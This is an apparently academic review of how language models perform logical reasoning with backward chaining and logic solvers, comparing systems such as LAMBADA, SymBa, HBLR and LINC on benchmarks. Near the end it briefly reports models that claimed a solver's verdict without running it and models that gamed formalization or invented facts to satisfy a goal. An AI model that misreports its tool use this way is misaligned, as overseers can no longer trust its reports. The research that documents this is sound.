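Kazemi and colleagues read 50 chain-of-thought proofs that had all reached the right verdict, and only 14 (28%) were correct. In the same check, 47 of LAMBADA's 50 proofs (94%) were correct, much too large a gap to be due to the choice of sample. The questions came from the version of ProofWriter without unknown cases, where chain-of-thought had seemed competitive.

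In 24 of the 50 answers, the model invented a fact or a rule. One proof used the rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel, which was not in the theory and did not follow from it. Other proofs ignored some of a rule's conditions. In one, the model concluded that Charlie is white because he is green, when the rule required him to be both green and nice.

A model can get the right verdict this way on ProofWriter. The word "not" is one clue, and Kazemi and colleagues found another in the rules. In 9.2% of the questions that need at least one step, the goal is identical to the consequent of some rule, and 98.9% of those goals are true. For example, if the goal is "The bear likes the cow" and a rule ends with "then the bear likes the cow", a model can answer "true" without checking whether the rule's condition is met.

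The word "not" in a goal is a much less useful clue when the test includes questions whose correct verdict is "unknown", because many goals with and without "not" then share that verdict. This probably contributes to chain-of-thought's lower scores on tests that include such questions. LAMBADA and selection-inference have less opportunity to use clues like this, because they build their verdicts from the answers to narrower questions.

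Kazemi and colleagues did not check the proofs of selection-inference, so their figures of 28% and 94% are for a method that writes its proof in one continuous output and a modular backward-chaining system, respectively.

### Writing the proof backwards

To test whether direction alone explained LAMBADA's success, Kazemi and colleagues changed the examples in the chain-of-thought prompt so that each proof ran from the goal to the facts. The model's verdicts were about as accurate as with forward proofs, lower when unknown questions were included and higher when they weren't, but the backward proofs were correct much less often.

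Splitting the task into modules wasn't enough either, since selection-inference scored lower than chain-of-thought at depth five, by 4 points on ProofWriter and 25 on PrOntoQA. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that backward chaining needs a modular system. But LAMBADA can also search, trying another rule when one fails, and selection-inference can't. A fair test of direction would give a forward system the same ability.

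The split between verdicts and proofs had already appeared in much smaller models. In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), Gontier, Reddy and colleagues trained language models with about 2.5 million parameters on puzzles about family relationships. In one puzzle, Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter. The model must work out how Florence is related to Betty.

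A forward proof first establishes that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, then that Florence is her granddaughter. Gontier and colleagues reversed the order of these sentences to make the backward version. They trained separate models on each kind of proof, using 300,000 puzzles with two, four or six given relationships, and tested the models on puzzles with two to ten.

On puzzles written in simple template sentences, models that wrote backward proofs gave more correct answers but fewer valid proofs than models that wrote forward proofs. Gontier and colleagues suggest that this is because a backward proof states the answer in its first sentence, so the model can copy it from there even if the rest of the proof is wrong. Models trained to answer without any proof often did best. None of the models did well on puzzles longer than those in training.

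The backward proof in the Florence example begins with the claim that Florence is Betty's granddaughter because Gregorio is Betty's grandson. The proof has not yet shown that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so the model has to produce the answer before writing the steps that lead to it. LAMBADA avoids this problem because it reaches a result for a goal only after checking the sub-goals. Reversing the sentences of a finished proof is therefore a poor test of backward chaining as a search method.

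### The order of the rules in the question

The order in which a model reads the rules also matters, even though it makes no logical difference. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated logic problems whose proofs need 4 to 12 rules. They listed the rules in forward-proof order, in reverse, and in three orders in between. Every goal was true, and they counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

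These are the scores on problems with 12 rules, all of them needed for the proof. The last column averages the three intermediate orders.

| Model | Forward order | Reverse order | Intermediate orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

All four models did best with the forward order. GPT-4-turbo generally did better with the reverse order than with the intermediate ones. Chen and colleagues connect this with backward chaining, because the reverse order puts the rule that yields the goal first. PaLM 2-L generally did worst with the reverse order. Adding ten irrelevant rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's scores to 57.5% with the forward order, 46.5% with the reverse order and 40.0% with the intermediate orders.

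The models also invented more facts when the rules were out of order. In the 12-rule problems, PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in forward order and in 30.0% when they were in reverse. Chen and colleagues think the models tend to use rules in the order listed and, when the next rule doesn't apply yet, make up the fact it needs. This may also explain some of the invented facts in Kazemi and colleagues' sample.

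School-level word problems showed a similar effect. Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences of 220 problems without changing the answers, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. They often looked for an order that made a model fail, so a random reordering would probably lower accuracy less.

These results help explain why forward proofs are easier for models to write, but they don't show which direction works better for a search, because Chen and colleagues changed the model's input without controlling the direction of its reasoning. A program that rechecks all the rules at each step should depend less on their order, whether it chains forward or backward.

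### HBLR: partly logic, partly English

A more recent system, HBLR ("hypothesis-driven backward logical reasoning"), comes closer to isolating the effect of direction, because its designers also tested a forward version. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented it in *From Hypothesis to Premises* at the 2026 AAAI conference.

HBLR first translates part of the question into *first-order logic*, a formal notation with variables and terms such as "for every". Li and colleagues avoided translating all of it because translation often fails on complicated text. When they had GPT-4 translate whole questions and passed the results to a solver, 90.5% of the answers were correct on PrOntoQA but only 43.0% on the law school admission questions in AR-LSAT.

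The translation has three stages:

1. A filter looks for sentences with a clear logical form, such as those containing "if" and "then".
2. A language model translates the sentences that pass.
3. The model compares each translation with the original, and HBLR keeps the English if the meaning may have changed.

For example, Li and colleagues start with the rule that someone takes an umbrella on any day when it might rain and they need to go out. HBLR translates this as ∀d (WillRain(d) ∧ GoingOut(d) → TakeUmbrella(d)), where ∀d means "for every day d", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The statement that the person is going to the office today becomes GoingOut(Today). The forecast of a high probability of rain stays in English, because probable rain is not quite the same as rain. With GPT-4, an average of 15.7% of the text stayed in English, from 2.7% on LogicalDeduction, a set of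 puzzles about putting objects in order, to 37.0% on AR-LSAT.

HBLR then reasons about this mixture without a solver. It takes the conclusion as its first hypothesis, H, and repeats the following steps up to a fixed limit:

1. The language model uses the premises and H to produce a new statement, Z.
2. If Z contradicts the premises or H, return "false".
3. If Z supports the premises or H, return "true".
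4. Otherwise, make Z the new hypothesis and continue.

If HBLR reaches the limit, it returns "unknown". A separate check looks for faulty steps and has the model rewrite the reasoning if it finds any.

### The test of HBLR with a forward version

For the forward version, Li and colleagues replaced the backward loop with chain-of-thought prompting and kept the step checking. The table also includes two other systems that translate the whole question into logic. Logic-LM passes the translation to a solver, and SymbCoT has a language model reason with it. All scores are label accuracies with GPT-4.

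| Test set | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM | SymbCoT | HBLR, forward | HBLR, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 94.8% | 90.5% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 83.4% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 44.1% |

The backward version beat the forward one on every test set, by an average of 5.69 percentage points. The largest gain was 8.2 points on ProofWriter, and the smallest was 4.0 points on PrOntoQA. The paper's main results give a slightly higher AR-LSAT score for HBLR, 44.7%, which would raise the average gain to 5.8 points.

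On average, HBLR scored 13.9 points above ordinary chain-of-thought. The forward version scored 8.2 points above it, so translation and checking seem to have helped more than the change of direction. In a separate test, HBLR's partial translation averaged 7.2% higher than using only English and 4.7% higher than translating everything. But on PrOntoQA, full translation did slightly better, probably because the dataset's sentences are so regular.

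This test is better evidence about the effect of direction than the comparison between LAMBADA and selection-inference, because more of the system stayed the same. But the backward version used a loop with explicit tests for stopping, while the forward version used chain-of-thought prompting. Some of the 5.69-point difference could come from the loop, and a forward loop with the same tests would have been a closer comparison.

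Li and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning in correct answers was necessary, by removing every step the conclusion didn't need and calculating how much of the text was left. On ProofWriter, 81.6% of HBLR's text remained, compared with 59.1% of SymbCoT's. HBLR's share was also higher on the other four datasets, by 11 to 22 percentage points. This fits the idea that starting from the goal avoids irrelevant conclusions, although the two systems differ in other ways.

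HBLR beat chain-of-thought by an average of about 6 points with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, versus 14 points with GPT-4. With the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, HBLR scored 49.8% on LogicalDeduction, below Logic-LM's 69.1%, because Logic-LM left the reasoning to a solver.

### Is HBLR's loop backward chaining, and is it sound?

In strict backward chaining, the reasoner looks for what would establish the goal and never assumes that the goal is true. HBLR's loop starts by assuming the conclusion, and its first step doesn't specify how Z should relate to H. Z could be a condition that would establish H, as in backward chaining, or it could follow from H, in which case the system is reasoning forwards from an assumption.

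The difference affects whether the loop is *sound*, meaning that it answers "true" or "false" only when the premises justify that verdict.

Suppose first that Z follows from H. If Z contradicts the premises, and the premises are consistent, H must be wrong, so the verdict "false" is justified (*proof by contradiction*). But Z agreeing with the premises isn't enough to justify "true". For example, take the rule "Tall people are loud", the fact "Ben is loud" and the conclusion "Ben is tall". If Ben is tall, he must be loud, which agrees with the given fact. However, he might be loud for some other reason, so the correct verdict is "unknown".

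If Z is a condition that would establish H, "true" is justified when Z covers the whole antecedent and the premises establish it. But "false" isn't justified when the premises contradict Z. For example, if the conclusion is "Anna is green", the rule is "Nice people are green", and a fact states that Anna is not nice, this rule can't show that Anna is green, but another rule might. LAMBADA would try any other such rules and return "unknown" if none worked.

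Neither reading makes both verdicts sound. The loop as written also keeps only one current hypothesis, with no list of sub-goals or other rules to try. The language model may consider these when it produces Z, and the checking step may catch some invalid inferences, but the procedure doesn't guarantee either.

HBLR's high scores suggest that GPT-4 often reasoned better than the loop requires. Li and colleagues measured only label accuracy, so the scores don't show how often GPT-4's proofs were valid. HBLR is best described as goal-directed reasoning by a language model, with elements of both backward chaining and proof by contradiction.

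### Backward chaining against forward search

*LogicTree* provides the comparison missing from the LAMBADA paper, because it tests LAMBADA against tree-of-thought, a forward search that can also return to earlier choices. Its authors, Kang He and Kaushik Roy, rebuilt the older methods on three newer models and checked the proofs by hand. Tree-of-thought did slightly better than LAMBADA with GPT-4o, as reported earlier, and the average proof accuracies with the other two models were similar:

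| Model | Chain-of-thought | Selection-inference | LAMBADA | Tree-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 55.8% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 73.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 83.4% |

Kazemi and colleagues' finding that LAMBADA beats selection-inference held up, with a gap of about 10 points for every model. But forward search did as well as LAMBADA or slightly better, which suggests that much of LAMBADA's original advantage came from its ability to search.

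The results varied by test set. LAMBADA beat tree-of-thought with all three models on a harder version of PrOntoQA, by 10 points with GPT-4o-mini, 7 with GPT-4o and half a point with Llama. Tree-of-thought beat LAMBADA with all three models on ProofWriter, by 2 to 6 points.

He and Roy also examined individual steps in 100 ProofWriter questions with GPT-4o. LAMBADA selected relevant statements more accurately, while tree-of-thought drew more accurate conclusions from the statements it had selected. He and Roy suggest that forward inferences are easier for models because most of their training text runs from premises to conclusions. Backward chaining therefore seems to make selection easier but each inference somewhat less accurate.

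On ParaRules, which uses less regular English, LAMBADA beat selection-inference by only 2.3 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with Llama, but by 10.7 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Kazemi and colleagues hadn't tested selection-inference on ParaRules, citing its poor results elsewhere and the number of model calls it needed.

He and Roy propose a competing method in *LogicTree* and rebuilt the older ones themselves, so their comparison is not a neutral replication. Lee and Hwang also re-tested LAMBADA while developing a rival system. But He and Roy had less reason to favor either LAMBADA or selection-inference over the other than to favor their own system over both, so their finding that LAMBADA is better than plain selection-inference is fairly good evidence.

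To help chain-of-thought, a rival method, Kazemi and colleagues added words such as "since" and "so" to its PrOntoQA examples, and accuracy at depth five rose substantially. But they tested selection-inference in its basic form, without the halter or beam search that Creswell and Shanahan had added. Those additions required training on labeled proofs, which LAMBADA does not need. In Creswell and Shanahan's own tests, search alone had added 25 points at depth five, about as much as LAMBADA's 26-point lead over basic selection-inference.

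## What did the first backward chainers leave out, and does a logic solver repair it?

Two early backward-chaining methods for language models, least-to-most prompting and LAMBADA, each omit part of the procedure that Prolog has used since the 1970s. Least-to-most prompting can't return to an earlier choice after a dead end, and LAMBADA can't carry a variable's value from one sub-goal to the next. Lee and Hwang's SymBa fills both gaps by having a solver run the proof while a language model supplies the facts and rules. SymBa gave more correct answers than LAMBADA at about an eighth of the cost, though plain chain-of-thought was much better at arithmetic. The solver can only use what the model supplies, so a mistranslated sentence can still lead to a wrong answer.

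### SLD resolution in four steps

Prolog's procedure is SLD resolution, short for "selective linear definite clause resolution". The program keeps a list of goals that it still has to prove, G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ. Suppose a rule has the consequent H and the conditions B₁, …, Bₘ. If some choice of values for the variables, θ, makes G₁ and H identical, the program replaces G₁ with the rule's conditions and applies θ to the whole list:

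(B₁, …, Bₘ, G₂, …, Gₙ)θ

A fact counts as a rule without conditions, so it removes a goal and adds none. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Lee and Hwang illustrate this with three facts (Alan is young, Bob is young, Bob is round) and one rule: if someone is young and round, Charlie is cold. The goal is "Charlie is cold". They divide the procedure into four steps:

1. *Search* for a fact or rule that matches the goal. Here, the rule's consequent matches.
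2. *Decompose* the goal into the rule's conditions, "X is young" and "X is round", where X is the unnamed person.
3. *Pass values on* to the other sub-goals. The fact that Alan is young proves the first sub-goal if X is Alan, so the second becomes "Alan is round".
4. *Backtrack* if a sub-goal fails. Nothing makes Alan round, so the program goes back to "X is young" and tries Bob. The second sub-goal becomes "Bob is round", which is a fact.

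Without backtracking, the program would stop at Alan and miss the proof. If it didn't pass values on, it could prove that someone is young and that someone is round without checking that they are the same person. It would then conclude that Charlie is cold even if Alan were the only young person and Bob the only round one.

A backward chainer also has to pass values up from a sub-goal to the goal. If the goal is "X is round", the user wants to know the value of X, such as Bob.

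For rules without negation, SLD resolution proves only what follows from the theory, and it can prove anything that does, given the right choices. A depth-first program can still miss a proof if it follows an endless branch first.

### Least-to-most prompting can't revise its plan

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a question into easier ones and answer them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. For example, if Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, the model finds how many they have together by first working out how many Anna has, which is 7, and then adding Elsa's 5 to get 12.

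The method works very well when it is obvious how to break the problem down. When asked to join the last letters of 12 words, an OpenAI model scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain-of-thought. On SCAN, which requires turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the scores were 99.7% and 16.2%.

The gain on GSM8K word problems was small (62.4% against 60.9%), but it grew to six points on problems that need at least five steps. When Zhou and colleagues broke the problems down by hand, the model could solve nearly every problem it had failed. It could answer the smaller questions but often didn't produce the right ones.

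In least-to-most prompting, the model lists all its questions before it answers any of them. In the example about Charlie, the model might plan to ask whether Alan is young and whether he is round. The second answer is no, and the plan contains no question about Bob.

Lee and Hwang found a similar failure in a puzzle about family relationships, where the goal was to prove that Danielle is Harry's niece. The model's first subquestion was who Danielle's father was, and its answer was Dale. The second was who Dale's brother was, and the answer was "unknown". The last was whether Danielle is Harry's niece, and the model answered yes, which was correct but not supported by anything in the trace.

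### LAMBADA can't connect its sub-goals

LAMBADA backtracks by trying another rule when one fails. It also passes values from a goal to its sub-goals, so the goal "Anna is green" leads to the sub-goal "Anna is nice". But it then treats each sub-goal separately.

To prove that Danielle is Harry's niece, LAMBADA produced the sub-goals that Danielle is someone's daughter and that Harry is someone's brother. It proved the first with Dale and the second with Kenneth, and concluded that the goal was proved. The conclusion follows only if Dale and Kenneth are the same person.

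LAMBADA also can't pass a result from a subgoal up to its parent goal. In one word problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 meters, 3 times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. LAMBADA worked out that he runs 9 sprints and found that each is 60 meters, but it couldn't combine these into 540 meters.

Kazemi and colleagues did not design LAMBADA for such questions. They tested it only on deciding whether statements were true, false or unknown, and Lee and Hwang note that the proofs in those tests didn't need sub-goals linked by a shared person.

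### How SymBa divides the work

SymBa's solver starts with an empty database and a goal in formal notation. Whenever it can't prove a goal, the program calls the language model for a statement that might help. Suppose the goal is `is(alan, cold)` and the text is "Alan is young. Bob is round. All young people are cold."

1. The solver fails because its database is empty. The program gives the model the goal and the text, and the model picks out "All young people are cold".
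2. In a separate call, the model translates this as is(X, cold) :- is(X, young), where ":-" means "if".
3. The program checks that the notation is valid and that the consequent matches the goal. The rule passes, so the program adds it to the database.
4. The solver tries again and reaches the sub-goal is(alan, young), which it can't prove either. The model finds and translates "Alan is young", and the solver completes the proof.

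The model never has to translate the sentence about Bob, because no goal concerns it.

The check in step 3 removes statements that don't fit the goal, but it can't detect an invented statement that fits. If the text didn't say that Alan is young and the model supplied the fact anyway, the check would accept it. In early trials, the models often made up statements to suit the goal. Lee and Hwang reduced this by adding prompt examples where the text contains nothing useful and the correct response is that no fact or rule applies.

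### Accuracy on seven test sets

Lee and Hwang, who presented SymBa at the 2025 NAACL conference, tested it on seven sets of questions. Besides ProofWriter, ParaRules and PrOntoQA, they used Birds-Electricity, which has similar puzzles about birds and circuits, and CLUTRR, which has stories about families. The other two, MAWPS and GSM8K, contain arithmetic word problems. These are the label accuracies with GPT-4 Turbo, including the chain-of-thought scores from the paper's appendix:

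| Test set | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| Birds-Electricity | 81.2% | 88.2% | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| ParaRules | 60.5% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% | 87.5% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CLUTRR | 84.5% | 81.5% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
| MAWPS | 99.1% | 84.3% | 0% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.2% | 60.6% | 0% | 63.8% |

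SymBa beat chain-of-thought by 9 to 19 points on the first three sets and roughly matched it on PrOntoQA and CLUTRR, but trailed by 30 points on GSM8K. Results were similar with two other models from 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, except that SymBa also clearly led on CLUTRR. Chain-of-thought led on GSM8K by at least 22 points with every model. A solver therefore helped with the kind of puzzle it was built for, but on word problems, translating the text into formal rules seems to have hurt accuracy more than the solver improved it.

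Lee and Hwang also read 30 proofs of correctly answered questions from each system. On CLUTRR, they accepted all of SymBa's proofs, 47% of least-to-most prompting's and 13% of LAMBADA's, so most of LAMBADA's right answers there were luck. On ProofWriter, they accepted 90% for both SymBa and LAMBADA, and 50% for least-to-most prompting, so the solver didn't improve on LAMBADA's proofs in that sample. The sample left out proofs that involve negation.

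### LAMBADA's 4.7% on proofs with negation

Negation accounts for much of the difference between SymBa and LAMBADA on ProofWriter. Lee and Hwang divided the 300 questions by whether a proof or disproof exists and whether it includes a "not":

| Questions | Number | Least-to-most | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with negation | 97 | 77.6% | 4.7% | 72.2% |
| Proof without negation | 76 | 72.4% | 73.2% | 59.6% |
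| No proof either way | 127 | 65.6% | 98.2% | 97.4% |

They attribute the 4.7% to how LAMBADA breaks up a rule. Suppose "Kind and young people are nice" is the only rule about being nice, and the goal is "Ben is not nice". Under a closed-world assumption, a proof only needs to show that Ben is not kind *or* that he is not young. LAMBADA instead tries to show that he is kind *and* young, and returns "unknown" when this fails.

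That verdict would be correct in an open world, which Kazemi and colleagues designed LAMBADA for. Lee and Hwang used the closed-world version of ProofWriter, so the 4.7% partly measures how LAMBADA performs under an assumption it wasn't designed for.

The figure may also be wrong. LAMBADA's three scores average 61.6% when weighted by the number of questions, but its reported overall score is 69.7%. If the other figures are right, its score on proofs with negation would be about 30%, which is still poor.

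SymBa scored nearly 14 points lower than LAMBADA on proofs without negation. A separate test suggests that this was because the model often missed general rules. When SymBa needed a general rule, such as "If someone is red then they are round", the model found it only about 51% of the time, compared with about 92% for rules that named a particular thing, such as "If wire is metal then wire conducts electricity". Selection had also been the weak part of selection-inference and LAMBADA, and a solver doesn't fix it, because it can't use a rule that the model overlooks.

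### Which parts of SymBa mattered

Lee and Hwang measured the effect of each missing step by removing backtracking and value passing from SymBa's solver in turn, leaving the language-model part unchanged.

| Version | ProofWriter | Birds-Electricity | CLUTRR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SymBa | 79.8% | 94.4% | 84.3% | 63.8% |
| No backtracking | 76.3% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| No values passed on from sub-goals | 80.5% | 92.2% | 68.3% | 0% |

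Backtracking added 12 points on Birds-Electricity and 15 on CLUTRR, but only 2 on GSM8K. Passing values on was essential for arithmetic and important for family relationships. It made no real difference on ProofWriter, because the goal usually contains the name of the only person who matters. The gap in LAMBADA shown by the example about Alan, Bob and Charlie is therefore real, but it rarely matters on ProofWriter. Even without value passing, SymBa scored 11 points higher than LAMBADA on ProofWriter, and Lee and Hwang again attribute the difference to negation.

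Changes to the language-model part often had larger effects. Accuracy on ProofWriter fell by 23 points when the model had to find and translate a statement in one call. Removing the examples of unhelpful text from the search prompts lowered accuracy on Birds-Electricity by 30 points. Removing the check that a statement matches the goal lowered accuracy by 7 points on ProofWriter and 9 on CLUTRR, but had almost no effect on GSM8K.

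Some removals even raised the score. GSM8K accuracy rose by 4 points without the examples of unhelpful text, but the model then sometimes supplied the answer as a fact, which the solver accepted with nothing left to prove. For example, when asked how much Nancy owed for overdue library books, the model stated the answer, 6, instead of the charges and the rule for adding them up.

### What 300 questions cost

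Lee and Hwang recorded the resources each method used for the 300 ProofWriter questions. A token is a word or part of a word, and the prices are what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo at the time.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 37 | $8 |
| SymBa | 0.88 | 69 | $27 |
| Least-to-most | 1.49 | 71 | $47 |
| LAMBADA | 6.63 | 1,438 | $222 |

LAMBADA used 7.5 times as many tokens as SymBa and took 21 times as long. Both systems search, but LAMBADA calls the language model to match rules with goals and to break goals into subgoals, while SymBa's solver does both with very little computation.

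SymBa was 9 points more accurate than chain-of-thought, but it used over four times as many tokens and took nearly twice as long. The cost per correct answer was about 4 cents for chain-of-thought, 11 cents for SymBa and $1.06 for LAMBADA. Prices have changed since, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts.

### Translating the whole question first

A simpler way to use a solver is to have the model translate the whole problem at the start. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) did this with a different solver for each kind of problem. For ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, it used a program that chains both forwards and backwards.

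With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored 79.7% on ProofWriter, compared with 68.1% for chain-of-thought. It did worse than chain-of-thought on PrOntoQA, with 83.2% against 98.8%, even though the solver could run every translation. A formula can follow the rules of the notation and still mean something different from the sentence it translates. In one puzzle about rankings, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and produced the constraint Dan > Eve, which was valid notation, so the solver could not detect the error.

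Pan and colleagues also gave the solver's error messages to the model so it could revise its formulas. On FOLIO, this raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%. Among those that ran, the share with the right answer fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The messages helped the model correct its notation but contained no information about meaning.

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model translate each question into logical formulas ten times, ran a theorem prover on every version and took the most common verdict. On 360 open-world ProofWriter questions, GPT-4 scored 98.3% this way, 26 points higher than with chain-of-thought, and its accuracy hardly changed with depth. When the model wrote the formulas but did the logic itself, it did no better than when it answered directly, so the improvement came from the prover.

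On FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied, LINC scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Olausson and colleagues found three kinds of translation failure:

- The formulas left out something too obvious for the text to mention. From the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, the prover couldn't conclude that Harry gained knowledge, partly because no formula said that Harry is a person.
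- The model packed several properties into one symbol. It translated a statement about a Nazi German politician as NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt), and the prover then couldn't tell that Schmidt was German.
- The formulas broke the rules of the notation. This affected 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a much smaller model.

Lee and Hwang suggest that SymBa can avoid some of these failures because it translates each statement with a particular goal in mind. If the goal is is(schmidt, german), the program would reject a translation that uses the symbol for a Nazi German politician, because it doesn't match the goal. If a rule applies only to people, "Harry is a person" becomes a sub-goal, which at least shows what is missing.

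Lee and Hwang didn't test SymBa against Logic-LM or LINC. LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter and SymBa scored 79.8%, but the two studies used different question sets and versions of GPT-4, and LINC had ten attempts at each question. For template English, there is little evidence that translating one statement at a time works better than translating everything. For less regular text, HBLR is a compromise that leaves the hardest sentences in English.

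### Checking one claim at a time

In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the model does the reasoning and a program checks each step. The system is mainly for grid puzzles, such as working out which of three people owns which pet and lives in which house. On each turn, the model makes one claim, for example that Bob's house is blue. The program keeps a table of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that contradicts it, and fills in whatever follows from the accepted claims. In a second version, the program also names the open question with the fewest possible answers left, as a hint.

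With Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, SymStep solved 12 of 14 puzzles without hints and all 14 with them. On 35 puzzles from a public collection, it solved 28 without hints and 34 with them. Chain-of-thought solved none in either set. The zeros are surprising because some of the public puzzles involve only two houses. Usmanova and colleagues found that their program for reading answers had failed on the wordier output of a larger model, Claude Sonnet, which made Sonnet's baseline scores unusable. They treat Haiku's zeros as genuine, but the size of SymStep's lead over chain-of-thought remains doubtful.

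A smaller experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing versions of SymStep with each other. On six puzzles, each tried three times, the version with hints but no reported contradictions solved every one. The version that reported contradictions but gave no hints solved 72%. It failed when the model went in circles; the model rarely made a contradictory claim. Again, the model found it harder to choose what to work on than to take a valid step. The hints also supplied much of the reasoning, because the program had already filled in about 60% of the answers.

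SymStep's guarantee is weaker than that of a solver using SLD resolution, which ensures that the conclusion follows from the formal statements. SymStep ensures only that the model's claims don't contradict each other, because its table contains the claims but not the clues. If a clue rules out Alice having a dog and the model claims that she has one, the program accepts the claim unless it conflicts with an earlier one.

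### Checking the translation

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a valid proof and a faithful translation, and reports that a language model acting as judge catches obvious inventions but misses subtle changes. Letting the model operate the solver adds another risk. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models sometimes reported a solver's verdict without running the code. They answered that a conclusion followed from the premises, or contradicted them, when the real solver found neither. In SymBa, Logic-LM and LINC, an ordinary program runs the solver, so the model can't skip that step.

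*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without relying on a language model's judgment. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. If the grammar can't fully analyze a sentence, the system gives no verdict.

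When Clark and Katz passed only approved translations to a solver, every answer was correct, but this counts only the questions the system answered. The approval check also helped models repair faulty translations. They succeeded in 4.8% of cases without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they could see the closest reading from the grammar, which nearly gives them the solution.

A formula can also match a legitimate reading that the writer didn't intend. Because the grammar analyzes one sentence at a time, it can't supply a fact the text leaves out, such as that Harry is a person.

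## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if its steps produced the answer. A chain-of-thought gives little assurance of this, because the model can refer back to the question at every word. It can settle on an answer early and write steps that lead there, or write sound steps and then not use them. Kazemi and colleagues found that only 28% of the chain-of-thought proofs accompanying correct verdicts were correct, which shows that the verdict can be only loosely connected to the written steps.

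Modular systems limit the input to each model call. In selection-inference, the inference module never receives the question, and the answer comes from the last statement it writes. Creswell and colleagues call the resulting trace *causal* because each step depends on earlier ones. They contrast it with explanations that a model writes alongside its answer or afterwards, and they place chain-of-thought somewhere in between. LAMBADA and SymBa have a similar advantage because an ordinary program works out the verdict from what the modules return.

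This argument is about how the modules fit together. It doesn't explain how a module arrives at its own output.

### Connected traces and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan state the requirements for a good trace in two definitions. Let C be the theory, and let step k consist of a selection sₖ (a set of statements) and an inference iₖ (one new statement).

- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection sₖ is either in C or is an earlier inference iⱼ, where j < k.
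- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every inference iₖ follows logically from its selection sₖ.

In the Anna and Ben theory, a trace that cites "Ben is kind" is not connected, because that statement was neither supplied nor derived. A trace is connected but not valid if it selects "Kind and young people are nice", "Anna is kind" and "Ben is tall", then infers "Anna is nice". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from those three statements.

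The design ensures that the steps are connected, because the selection module can only point to existing statements by their labels. Withholding the question from the inference module encourages valid inferences but doesn't guarantee them. If every inference is correct, the whole trace is valid.

Creswell and Shanahan call reasoning faithful when the system's computations mirror logical validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the word in the causal sense, calling a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. It notes that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. An unfaithful trace can also be correct, as when a chain-of-thought contains a flawless proof that had no effect on the answer.

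Later work still uses the idea of a connected trace. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates a model's reasoning into a formal notation in which every premise must be an initial fact, an assumption from the context or an earlier claim. Each step also has a type, such as calculation or deduction, which determines how a program verifies it.

### Taking away the facts

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether systems used the theory by removing information that the answer required. On EntailmentBank's science questions, they replaced the theory with one from another question. On ProofWriter, they removed the facts and kept only the rules needed for the proof. The table compares selection-inference, with its halter but without search, with two models that write a proof and an answer in one output.

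| System | EntailmentBank, correct theory | EntailmentBank, swapped theory | ProofWriter, full theory | ProofWriter, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference, halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof and answer in one output | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

With a swapped theory, selection-inference lost most of its accuracy, while the model that writes proof and answer together kept almost half, scoring 30.0%. That score isn't strong evidence that the model could answer correctly without the theory, because these questions typically have four options and guessing would score about 25%. Selection-inference could score below the guessing rate because it can answer "Unknown", which is the right response when the theory has been swapped.

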